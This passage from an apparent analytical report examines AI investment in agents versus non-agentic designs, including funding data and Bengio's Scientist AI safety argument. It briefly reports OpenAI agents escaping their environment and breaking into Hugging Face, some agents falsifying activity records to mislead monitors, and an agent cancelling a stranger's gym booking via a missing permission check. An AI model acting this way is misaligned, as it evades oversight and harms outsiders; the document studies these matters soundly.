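The amount AI companies raised in 2025 does not by itself show a rush into agents. They raised almost exactly as much, $257.3 billion, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when hardly anyone was selling agents. AI's share of investment has grown since then mainly because investment in everything else fell from more than $540 billion in 2021 to about $168 billion in 2025.

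The big jump in AI funding came in 2026. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, report that AI companies in the United States raised $355.9 billion in the first half of the year, or 86% of American venture capital. AI's share was 50.9% in 2024 and 65.4% in 2025, according to the NVCA (2026), the trade association for American venture investors. For the first nine months of 2026, Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, puts it at 82.7% of $515.8 billion. Unless the first-half figures have changed since, AI companies raised about $71 billion in the third quarter, down from an average of $178 billion a quarter in the first half.

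Funding swings this much because a few deals dominate it. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43% of all startup funding worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Announced sums can also overstate the new money. Investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before the company announced it, according to Stanford and colleagues.

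Venture capital figures also leave out what companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on their own AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of all kinds within the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times what AI companies raised in venture capital worldwide that year.

### What a dollar for a general model pays for

None of these totals shows what share of AI investment goes to agents, which is the important number for the forecast that agents will win. The largest recipients are the hardest to classify, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all sell both chatbots and agents built on the same models. CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026) reports that companies that develop large language models took 41% of all AI funding in 2025, with $41 billion going to OpenAI, $32.5 billion to Anthropic and $12.8 billion to xAI.

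Suppose a lab raises $10 billion. It spends $5 billion on pretraining a language model, $2 billion on training the model to carry out long tasks, $1 billion on tuning it to answer questions, and $2 billion on chips that serve both chat and agent customers. Counting only the spending that is plainly for agents puts their share at 20%, while counting everything agents use puts it at 90%. More detailed accounts wouldn't settle which figure is right, because the pretraining improves both products.

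Data firms don't try to make this split. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends Preview* files Anthropic's $13 billion round and xAI's $10 billion round under "horizontal platforms", meaning general-purpose systems. The largest category in the OECD figures is IT infrastructure and hosting, with $109.3 billion in 2025, and a data centre can run any kind of AI. The same label can also cover different companies in different datasets. The OECD counts only $35.3 billion for all generative AI firms in 2025, which is less than CB Insights counts for OpenAI alone, so it presumably files much of OpenAI's money under another category.

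OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to go public. Their prospectuses may eventually show revenue by product, but they are less likely to show research spending by product, which would be more useful here.

### Why totals for "agentic AI" disagree

Some analysts avoid the problem by leaving out the big labs and counting only companies that specialise in agents. Their totals still differ several-fold.

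In July 2025, Axios (2025) reported a count of agentic AI funding by PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. PitchBook's *Agentic AI* (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026), published the following April, gives a much larger count. *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026*, by New Market Pitch, gives a third. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it has an interest in the subject, but it lists every deal it counted, so anyone can check the sum. *Agentic AI Funding Hits $2.51B Year-to-Date* (Ellison, 2026), published on the news site Forkast, gives a fourth.

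| Count | Period | Total | Deals | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, as reported by Axios | First half of 2025 | Almost $2 billion | Not given | "AI agent startups" |
| Zabelin and Allaway (PitchBook) | 2025 | $24.2 billion | 1,311 | Companies that sell agents for a particular market; no general platforms such as OpenAI |
| New Market Pitch | July 2025 to June 2026 | $4.7 billion | 59 | Companies with over 80% of their activity in agents; announced deals only; no "copilots" that assist a person |
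| Ellison | First half of 2026 | $2.5 billion | 65 | Names no dataset |

The totals in the second and third rows differ mostly because the sources include different companies and deals. New Market Pitch excludes companies for which agents are one feature among several, as well as deals whose size was never announced. It found no qualifying deals in the Asia-Pacific region, whereas nearly 12% of PitchBook's agent companies are Asian. The smaller total is therefore certainly too low, though the larger one isn't necessarily right.

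PitchBook's two counts of investment in agent startups are also inconsistent. The earlier one puts it at almost $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and the later one at $24.2 billion for the whole year, which would mean that startups raised over $22 billion in the second half. PitchBook more likely widened its category. The earlier count put 2024 at about $2 billion. In the later one, $24.2 billion is just under 73% of what agent companies raised between 2015 and 2024, so the total for those ten years was about $33 billion. Much of that money must have gone to companies that sold ordinary software or chatbots at the time and now describe their products as agents.

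The fourth total has no clear origin. Ellison uses some of the same unusual category names as New Market Pitch, such as "Agent Execution Infrastructure", which suggests a common source. But the 31 deals from 2026 on New Market Pitch's list add up to $3.2 billion, while Ellison's total is smaller and covers twice as many deals.

Relabelling existing products as agents makes investment in agents appear to grow even when research hasn't changed. The research firm Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of products sold as agents are really agents, according to ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026*. A company that renames its chatbot an agent probably does so because it thinks investors and customers want agents, so the renaming is good evidence that many people expect agents to win.

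A single doubtful case can outweigh all of these totals. Cursor is a program for writing code. It can suggest the next few lines, which the programmer accepts or ignores, or it can take on a whole task and edit many files by itself. The OECD calls it a code editor, and New Market Pitch leaves it off its list of agent companies. In 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion, about two and a half times PitchBook's total for all agent startups in 2025. (The price goes to Cursor's owners and isn't new research money, but it tells other investors what such a company is worth.)

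These figures put agents' share of AI investment anywhere from about 9% to roughly half, depending on what is counted. The lower figure is PitchBook's $24.2 billion divided by the OECD's total for AI in 2025. The higher one also includes all the money that went to developers of language models. Even if the two-design model's illustrative tipping point of 37.5% were exactly right, nobody could tell from the published data whether investors had passed it.

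### Acquisitions and hiring

Acquisitions are easier to trace than research budgets because buyers announce them and usually say why. Three of the five largest sales of AI startups in the third quarter of 2025 involved agents, according to CB Insights data in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024’s Record Total of $108B*. Workday, which sells personnel software, paid $1.1 billion for Sana Labs, and the customer-service company NiCE paid $955 million for Cognigy. Analytics Insight's *Agentic AI M&A and Investment Report 2025* also lists ServiceNow's $2.85 billion purchase of Moveworks.

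Cognigy and Moveworks were both founded in 2016, when most people would have called their products chatbots. The companies that acquired them may have wanted their customers, their staff, or to be able to mention agents in the next annual report. An acquisition also moves existing engineers to a new employer, so it adds to research on agents only if the new owner gives them more resources or different work.

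Adept's history shows more directly how researchers have moved towards agents. Former Google and OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2022 to build AI that could operate ordinary software for users, and they raised about $415 million within roughly 15 months. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of the team, and later that year it put him in charge of a new agent laboratory. Adept had failed to become a business, but its people went on to do the same kind of work with far more computing power. When an investment in agents fails, the skills it paid for can survive and make the next investment cheaper, which is one way increasing returns work.

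Job adverts would be a weaker guide, even if someone counted them carefully. An employer that mentions agents in an advert may want someone to build them, sell them, protect its computers from them, or use them. The most important moves probably happen inside the leading labs. If a manager moves ten people from tuning a chatbot to work on long tasks, the lab doesn't advertise anything, and their job titles may not change.

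Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort. Dominguez reports an Anthropic finding that, by August 2026, agents at the company were doing six hours of work for every hour worked by a person. A lab in that position can expand its research on agents without hiring anyone, by giving more chips to the agents it already has.

### A research intern by September

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built the intern, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

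OpenAI both set this target and judged whether it had met it, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the system can do. The agent measurements described earlier are much better evidence, and they make the claim plausible. The target matters more here for how people respond to having a date.

Suppose a lab promises in October to have an AI intern by the following September. The intern has to run an experiment for several days, notice when it has gone wrong, and write up the result. To train a model to do this, the lab needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, software and an automatic way to grade the outcome. Engineers have to finish these by about February for the model to train on them in the spring, so managers must find the engineers before Christmas. The training run also needs many chips, which some other project has to give up. The heads of other teams can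 see where the chips are going, so they start to describe their own work as contributing to the intern. A team that wants to work on something like Scientist AI has little to offer by September and will probably have to wait.

By this stage the promise has become a requirement, as van Lente found with membranes. But within OpenAI it is still a plan, and it can become a self-fulfilling forecast only if people outside the company act on it.

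Expectations about agents could become self-fulfilling through suppliers. Labs buy some of their training environments from outside companies, and a supplier that expects several labs to want the same thing can afford to build more of it, at a lower price for each. However, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That was a month before Altman announced OpenAI's target, so the announcement can't have set Anthropic's direction, though it may have affected its pace.

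In December 2024 Google introduced Gemini 2.0 as a model "for the agentic era". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI systems to be able to work on complex problems by themselves for hours, days or even weeks by late 2026 or early 2027. Two months later Microsoft declared "the age of AI agents" at its annual developer conference. No later event could prove Google's and Microsoft's slogans wrong, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave dates that outsiders can hold them to and their own managers can plan around.

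So many companies made similar forecasts within a year that it is hard to identify one that came first and prompted the rest. They may have influenced one another, and may also have all noticed that language models were getting good enough to use software.

There is better evidence that the companies respond to one another's speed. Axios describes executives and researchers who believe they are in a race that no lab can safely slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, complained that it and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not. In each case, one side goes fast because it expects another to, which is how a self-fulfilling expectation works. But these people were talking about speed, and none of them said that they would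 rather build tools and were building agents only because their rivals were.

A company may still pause work when it has a deadline. The month before OpenAI announced its intern, some of its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models.

The 2028 target could have a larger effect than the intern did. If agents can do AI research, each improvement in agents speeds up the next, and whichever design is ahead when that starts may quickly extend its lead. But an automated researcher could run experiments on Scientist AI just as well, if somebody paid for the chips, and that would make it cheaper for a neglected design to catch up.

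### Gartner's two forecasts of 40%

Companies that buy AI often rely on analysts' forecasts. In two well-known forecasts relayed by Ellison, Gartner predicts that 40% of business applications will include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, and that customers will cancel roughly 40% of today's agent projects by 2027.

Both forecasts could easily come true. A company might start ten agent projects, cancel four, and put the other six into the software it sells. Yet people quote the first forecast to show that agents are winning and the second to show that they are overhyped.

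Of the two forecasts, the one about adoption can more easily come true because companies believe it. A software company that reads it may worry that its product will be among the 60% without an agent, and it can add one whether or not customers use it. If enough companies do so, Gartner will have been right. Actual use seems to be far behind. Ellison also cites a McKinsey finding that fewer than 10% of companies had deployed such agents at "functional scale". The adoption forecast concerns what is on sale, so it could come true this month and still be little evidence of whether agents are useful.

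The cancellation forecast could affect whether it comes true. A finance director who has read it may shut down a struggling project sooner, but a more careful manager may choose better projects in the first place, which would reduce cancellations.

Some analysts also tell investors where to put their money. Zabelin and Allaway say they wrote their note to identify "where new capital should be deployed" as agents spread through business. They favour cybersecurity, software for programmers and office productivity, because customers in those fields can adopt agents quickly and measure the gains. An investor who follows this advice adds to the total that PitchBook will report next year, and a larger total will make the field look more promising to the next investor.

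Still, investors have not yet put money behind every forecast about agents. In July 2026 another PitchBook analyst, Yang (2026), argued in *Machine Economy Rising* that investors had not yet priced in a future market in which agents trade with one another and people are hardly involved.

### Did the money come before the revenue?

If the forecast that AI agents will win has drawn money into them, investors should have funded agents before they worked, whereas investment in response to demand should have come after sales.

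Some investors funded agent companies early. Adept's backers put in their $415 million before the company had a product of any importance. In March 2024 the startup Cognition showed a video of Devin, which it described as an AI software engineer, and within about a month investors had valued the company at $2 billion. Devin went on general sale only that December. In May 2026 Cognition raised another $1 billion, and Stanford and colleagues list its valuation as $26 billion.

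Cognition's early funding probably explains why the company did well out of coding agents, but it explains much less of why coding agents became good. Investors believed in agents before there was much to see, and two years later Cognition's agent, Devin, was worth a lot more. This resembles a self-fulfilling forecast, but Devin relied heavily on other companies' language models, which improved enormously over the same two years. Cognition's early money paid for the software around the model and for a sales team. Adept had more money, earlier, when the models were worse, and that wasn't enough.

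These early investments were also small. Adept and Cognition together had raised roughly $600 million by mid-2024, while Anthropic raised more than 50 times as much in 2025 alone.

Anthropic is a better test of the demand explanation, because its sales and share price are both on record for two dates. When it raised money in February 2026, the company reported annualized revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) of $14 billion. By mid-May this had reached $44 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), which attributes the growth to Anthropic's focus on business uses such as coding.

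| Anthropic in 2026 | February | May | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation before the new money | $350 billion | $900 billion | 2.6 times |
| Annualized revenue | $14 billion | $44 billion | 3.1 times |
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $25 | About $20 | Down by a fifth |

Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue at the end of those three months than at the start, so sales growth can account for the whole increase in its value. This favours the demand explanation, because investors who had simply become more excited about agents would have paid more per dollar of revenue. Paying $20 per dollar of revenue still makes sense only if they expect sales to keep growing fast, so the forecast supports the level of the valuation even if it doesn't explain the rise.

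Not all of this revenue comes from agents. In February Anthropic attributed about $2.5 billion of its $14 billion to Claude Code, its coding agent. Much of the rest came from businesses that pay to use its models in their own products, some of which are agents and some of which are tools. Outside analysts can't separate the two either. A 2025 CB Insights newsletter ranks companies by revenue in a single market for "coding AI agent & copilot" products.

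Programming is the closest thing so far to a fair contest between tools and agents, because the same customers could buy either one. GitHub began selling Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of code, in 2022. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent, in early 2025. Tools therefore had almost three years to win over programmers and their employers, but agents still grew quickly once they worked, much as VHS overtook Betamax despite Sony's head start. The growth of coding agents is probably the best commercial evidence that agents have an intrinsic advantage in at least one field. But computers can check programming work, which suits agents unusually well, so the result may not carry over to medicine or law.

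Zabelin and Allaway go further and write that investors are backing agents in general "based on real adoption and performance". That is harder to accept, because some customers seem to buy agents only because they expect everyone else to have them. The ITPro writer has heard from friends whose employers adopted fleets of agents without a plan for using them or a clear problem to solve. These are only anecdotes, but such sales would look like demand for agents even though they depended on the forecast that agents will win. They may not last, since 85% of chief information officers in a survey cited in the same article felt more pressure from their boards to show a return than they had in 2024.

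Investors also watch one another. Stanford and colleagues write that expectations of fast growth are raising the largest valuations in AI, which investors then use as a benchmark for younger companies. They also warn that high valuations can increase competition for shares in the most popular AI companies. An investor who values a new agent startup by comparing it with Cognition is relying on other investors' judgment of Cognition. Investment memos would show how common this is, but few firms publish them.

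The two explanations are also hard to separate because each reinforces the other over time. Anthropic's 2026 sales came from models it trained with money raised in 2024 and 2025, when its revenue was much smaller. Those earlier investors were betting on the future, but most were probably betting on language models in general, which could have become better chatbots if agents had disappointed. The labs themselves decided to turn the models into agents, and their internal budgets for 2024 and 2025 would show whether managers made that decision before or after customers started asking for agents.

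The next two years could show more clearly whether investors are responding only to demand or also to the expectation that agents will win. Gartner predicts that customers will cancel a large share of their agent projects by the end of 2027. If they do, investors who follow demand should stop funding the suppliers that lost those customers. If investors blame the customers and keep funding those suppliers, they must be investing partly because they expect agents to win.

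## How neglected non-agentic designs are

Most of the money in AI has gone to companies that build agents, often alongside chatbots. People who complain that non-agentic designs get too little may mean that the sum is small, that it is small compared with what agents get, or that it is smaller than the designs' prospects would justify if nobody assumed in advance that they would lose. Only the third complaint is about neglect. Perpetual-motion machines, for example, get almost no funding but aren't neglected, because they can't work.

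Suppose a foundation considers spending $100 million on a non-agentic design. It estimates that the money would raise the chance of a working system from 5% to 6%, and that a working system would be worth $50 billion to the public. The expected benefit is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. That is five times the cost, so the design is neglected. But suppose the foundation also believes that agents will win, and that even a working alternative would have only a 10% chance of finding users. The expected benefit falls to $50 million, half the cost, and the foundation doesn't fund the design. If every funder reasons this way, nobody builds the system or learns whether people would have used it.

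The foundation would be right not to fund the design if the one-in-ten figure came from trials in which users disliked it. A small budget is therefore weak evidence of neglect until we know why funders chose not to invest.

Deep learning, the use of large neural networks to find patterns in data, shows how hard neglect can be to judge. Many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, as Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) recount in *A narrowing of AI research?*, but it took off only in the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and could use chips developed for video games. Someone who called deep learning neglected in 1990 would have been right about its prospects, but extra money might have achieved little before the chips arrived.

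### Narrow predictors are doing well

Non-agentic AI as a whole is well funded and successful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of this work, announced a $600 million funding round in March 2025. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, launched that June with a twentieth of that amount.

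Google DeepMind also makes a hurricane model. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). That can give people on the coast an extra day to leave. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools, but human forecasters still make the final decision.

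Each of these systems answers one kind of question and learns from many past answers to it. Neither can assess a loan contract or suggest why an experiment failed. Chatbots can attempt both, but companies usually build them on the same goal-directed models as agents. Designers rarely try to keep a general-purpose system from acquiring any goals.

| System | Range of questions | Do its designers try to keep it free of goals? | Funding |
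|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, hurricane model | One subject | They train it only to predict | Large |
| Chatbots | Almost any | Usually not | Very large, but shared with agents |
| Scientist AI | Almost any, if it works | Yes | Small |

### Has AI research become narrower?

If researchers were abandoning alternatives to the leading design, their publications might show it. Klinger and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before peer review. They picked out the AI papers, used software to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics, and measured diversity in three ways.

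Suppose a field publishes 100 papers on four topics. If each topic has 25 papers, the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.25. If one topic has 85 papers and the others have 5 each, the sum is 0.73, so a measure of balance shows a large loss of diversity. The Weitzman measure shows none, because it depends only on how different the topics are, not on how many papers each has. The Rao–Stirling measure depends on both.

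Two measures of diversity, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while the number of AI papers kept growing fast. Some robustness checks showed a decline. The Weitzman measure also mostly levelled off, but at a different time. These results are better evidence that diversity stopped growing than that it shrank.

Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, including reinforcement learning, and on uses such as advertising, while universities did relatively more on health and ethics. But when the researchers compared 188 organisations individually, most of the estimated differences between companies and other organisations were too imprecise to rely on. MIT and Stanford had some of the least diverse research, along with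 Google and Microsoft.

The field's crowding into deep learning does not show that agents were displacing tools, because many deep learning systems of the time were tools that classified images or translated text. Scientist AI would also use neural networks.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They found that research was concentrating on fewer dominant themes, above all language models. Papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. The number of papers on agents also grew quickly, but from almost zero.

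| Topic label | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) | 27 | 100 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (looking up documents before answering) | 22 | 97 |
| Agent / LLM agents | 12 | 51 |
| World model (predicting how an environment will change) | 10 | 40 |

Khanbayov and Kurban combined several overlapping keywords for agents and still counted only a little over 150 papers in 2025, less than 1% of the 19,800 papers at these conferences. Agents were a small share of published research, though their share of investment may have been different. The count is probably too low, because a paper on training models for long tasks may appear under reinforcement learning, which had about 1,200 papers, and companies may not publish their best work on agents.

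Research on alternatives to agents is harder to count. The fast-growing topics that Khanbayov and Kurban highlight don't include tool AI, oracles or Scientist AI, but people who improve a tool seldom label their work "tool AI". Retrieval-augmented generation, which makes chatbots better at answering questions, had almost twice as many papers as the agent label. Agents use it too, so those papers can't be credited specifically to agents or to their alternatives.

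Khanbayov and Kurban also advise researchers to choose topics that are new, growing fast and already present at several conferences, and agentic AI meets these criteria. When they tested a version of this rule on older data, only 27% of the qualifying topics later surged, though that was twice the rate for all topics. Researchers who follow the advice and choose agents add to the next count of agent papers, just as investors who follow PitchBook's advice add to its next total.

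Evidence from two other recent studies is mixed. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that AI research moved towards agent systems between 2020 and 2025, but also towards safety and controllability. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022, though computer science appears to be an exception. In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall sharply, but much of the fall disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases. Papers on different subjects can look more alike because of their format.

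### Why Scientist AI has no goals

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a general-purpose system that stays non-agentic. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave three reasons for removing a system's goals instead of trying to choose good ones. First, people can't specify a goal precisely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching it, and more capable systems are better at finding those ways. Second, even when the goal is well specified, a system can learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in training. Third, staying switched on and gaining resources help a system achieve almost any goal, so even a harmless goal can lead to a struggle for control.

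For example, an agent that has to shorten a hospital's waiting list could find more time for operations or make appointments harder to book. A system that only estimates how long the list will be next month needs neither method.

Bengio and colleagues also want to limit Scientist AI to giving probabilities and explanations. Even these can influence events. For example, a prediction about an election might change how people vote. One proposed solution is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist, or in which its answers have no effect.

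They expect such a system to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings it closer to that solution. They expect agents to become less safe with more computation, because it helps them exploit flaws in their goals.

### Learning who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design mathematically. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). For the traveller to Edinburgh, y could be "the 6.15 will be more than twenty minutes late" and x could be "there are engineering works on the line".

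The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, a statistician starts with a probability for each possible account of how the world works, perhaps favouring shorter ones, and then raises or lowers it according to how well that account explains the data. Nobody can do this exactly for every possible account, so a neural network has to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as "the works will close one of the two tracks". The Predictor assigns a probability to each statement and uses the statements to improve its answer, and the user can read them as an explanation.

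An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it may also learn to imitate the flattery, bluffing and fear of death found there. To avoid this, the developers of a Scientist AI would use software to label each item of training data either as a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a "communication act", meaning that somebody said something.

If a rail company posts "the 6.15 will run on time", the dataset records only that the company made this statement on a certain date. The Explainer has to consider the claim's truth as one possible reason for the statement. If passengers, signal records and a rival company all support the claim, the simplest explanation is usually that it is true. If only the rail company makes it, a wish to sell tickets may explain it just as well. Similarly, a text in which someone begs to stay alive becomes evidence about that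 person, and there is no reason for the Predictor to copy the plea.

Bengio and colleagues specify that Scientist AI's Predictor should not start from an existing pretrained language model, because their safety argument depends on contextualised data. They could use the same kinds of network, chips and raw text as other developers, but would have to pay for pretraining again. Scientist AI therefore gains little from the trained models that other companies have spent so much on, though it may gain a lot from the methods and equipment produced by investment in agents.

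### Training without regard to consequences

Suppose developers train two Predictors that fit past data equally well, and use them to forecast petrol shortages in different cities. One happens to give more alarming forecasts. Drivers who hear them fill their tanks, which causes shortages and makes that Predictor more accurate. Developers who kept it for its accuracy would be selecting a system that makes its own forecasts come true, even if nobody wanted such a system.

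"Consequence-invariant" training rules this out. Developers cannot reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. They can compare versions only on a dataset fixed beforehand. They may record the empty pumps in a later dataset and train a new Predictor on it, but the record counts only as evidence about petrol and drivers.

The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effect of releasing an answer. Bengio and colleagues want each published probability to be one that the Predictor would still give after accounting for its publication. More than one probability may meet this condition. In the earlier S-shaped illustration, a Predictor whose answer everyone believed could correctly put the chance that agents will win at 0.35, 0.6 or 0.9. Separate software, called the scaffold, would choose among such answers by explicit rules that people can inspect, such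 as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Someone still has to write those rules, and in a case like this the rules could help decide which technology wins.

Consequence-invariance is a kind of mathematical symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not affect training. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts can influence the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it just as strongly towards −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong and that testing a finished system for it would be difficult.

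### What the safety bound says

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and add a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of that event too much. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it raises those odds by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate how much its own answers raise the odds.

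The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All the Predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training, can be grouped by how far they are from the honest target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply a group's fraction by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

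The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's usefulness depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, making 100 safety-critical errors with each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000.

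Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the figure has very little value as evidence. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery in one conversation will probably do so in the next, and if one misjudgment caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be back at 1%. They acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that are common anyway.

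C may be small because nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards harm. That removes the most obvious way for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but training could still favour them by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

The argument also assumes that the ideal Bayesian answer is safe when combined with the guardrail, that nobody has deliberately manipulated the training data, and that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency ward. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from lack of data, or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

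### What nobody has built

Bengio and colleagues leave testing these ideas to future work. Their 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualising data but gives no finished algorithm. They cite a 2022 method for estimating probabilities over causal structures, a much narrower task, as an early implementation of one part of the approach. No one has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose Scientist AI at the scale of a leading language model.

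A sceptical funder can reasonably object that there is no product to back, and supporters can reply that this is because hardly anyone has funded one. Small experiments could help settle the disagreement. The paper suggests training an existing language model further on contextualised data, which would not need a new pretraining run. Researchers could then check whether the model separates "is this true?" from "would people say this?", and whether its answers stay consistent when they rephrase or translate a question. The result would not prove that the full design is safe, but it would help funders estimate the chance of success, which the foundation in the earlier example had to guess. If inexpensive tests like this go unfunded, that is better evidence of neglect than the size of anyone's budget.

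### A guardrail for agents

Even a successful Scientist AI might not compete with agents, because its most prominent use is to supervise them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a setup where an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates its likely benefits and harms, and other software allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

An Australian user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A Predictor reviewing the proposed cancellation could have given a high probability that it would harm a stranger, in which case the agent would never have carried it out. The gym could also have prevented the problem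 with an ordinary permission check, which is much cheaper than a Scientist AI.

A guardrail also needs accurate information about what an agent is doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some of them developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. Lu and Bengio report that about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested this on a small scale. An honest Predictor that relied on such a record could still approve the wrong action.

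If guardrails work, they could strengthen the commercial case for agents. A one-second automatic check would remove most of the delay that the insurer's clerk caused in the earlier example. It would also reduce the harm that agents do to outsiders, which was the main reason the public might prefer tools in the two-design model. Funding for Scientist AI could then help to fulfil the forecast that agents will win.

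But supervising agents is only one of the three uses that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. The others are helping human scientists and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. A Predictor good enough to judge an agent's plans in medicine or software could also answer many of people's own questions about those subjects. Companies that want safer agents might therefore end up paying to develop an alternative to them. They might not use it as an alternative, though, since a company that can safely let an agent do the work may not want to go back to asking for advice.

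### From $30 million to $300 million

LawZero launched in June 2025 with about US$30 million, which Bengio said would last about 18 months. AI companies raised about 8,600 times as much in venture capital that year. LawZero's funding paid for a research group but was far too little to train a model that could compete with those of the leading labs.

In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to CAD 300 million, a little over US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada. The full sum would last more than ten years at LawZero's original spending rate of about $20 million a year, but a large training run could use it up much sooner.

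The sum is no longer small for academic research, but it is tiny compared with investment in agents. It equals about 0.3% of Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in 2026, and about 0.05% of what American AI companies raised in the first nine months of that year.

The commitment also counts against the idea that expecting agents to win will keep alternatives neglected for long. Two governments offered up to about seven times LawZero's launch budget within 15 months, while investors were putting record sums into companies that build agents. But the governments may still expect agents to win. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the funding as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity and make AI safe, and both are good reasons to pay for a guardrail even if agents dominate. The amount offered is also a maximum, so LawZero may receive less.

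Nearly all of this money goes to one organisation's version of one design. If LawZero fails, funders may conclude that general-purpose AI without goals doesn't work, even though LawZero will have tested only one way of building it. If its early experiments succeed, the case for spending more will be much stronger than it was in 2025. If money is still short after that, doubts about the design will be a less likely explanation.

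## Whether safety researchers' arguments discouraged work on tool AI

Companies have little reason to pay for an AI design whose main attraction is that it protects other people. AI safety researchers were therefore the obvious people to develop tool AI, oracles and designs like Scientist AI. But some of them had argued since 2011 that tool AI was dangerous or would not last, and this may have put others off. The charge that safety researchers discouraged this work has four premises:

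1. They argued that tool AI was unsafe or would not last.
2. People who could have worked on it believed them.
3. Those people worked on something else as a result.
4. Their work would have changed what companies built.

If only the last premise is false, the field lost some useful research, but companies would have built much the same systems anyway.

### A phone call in May 2011

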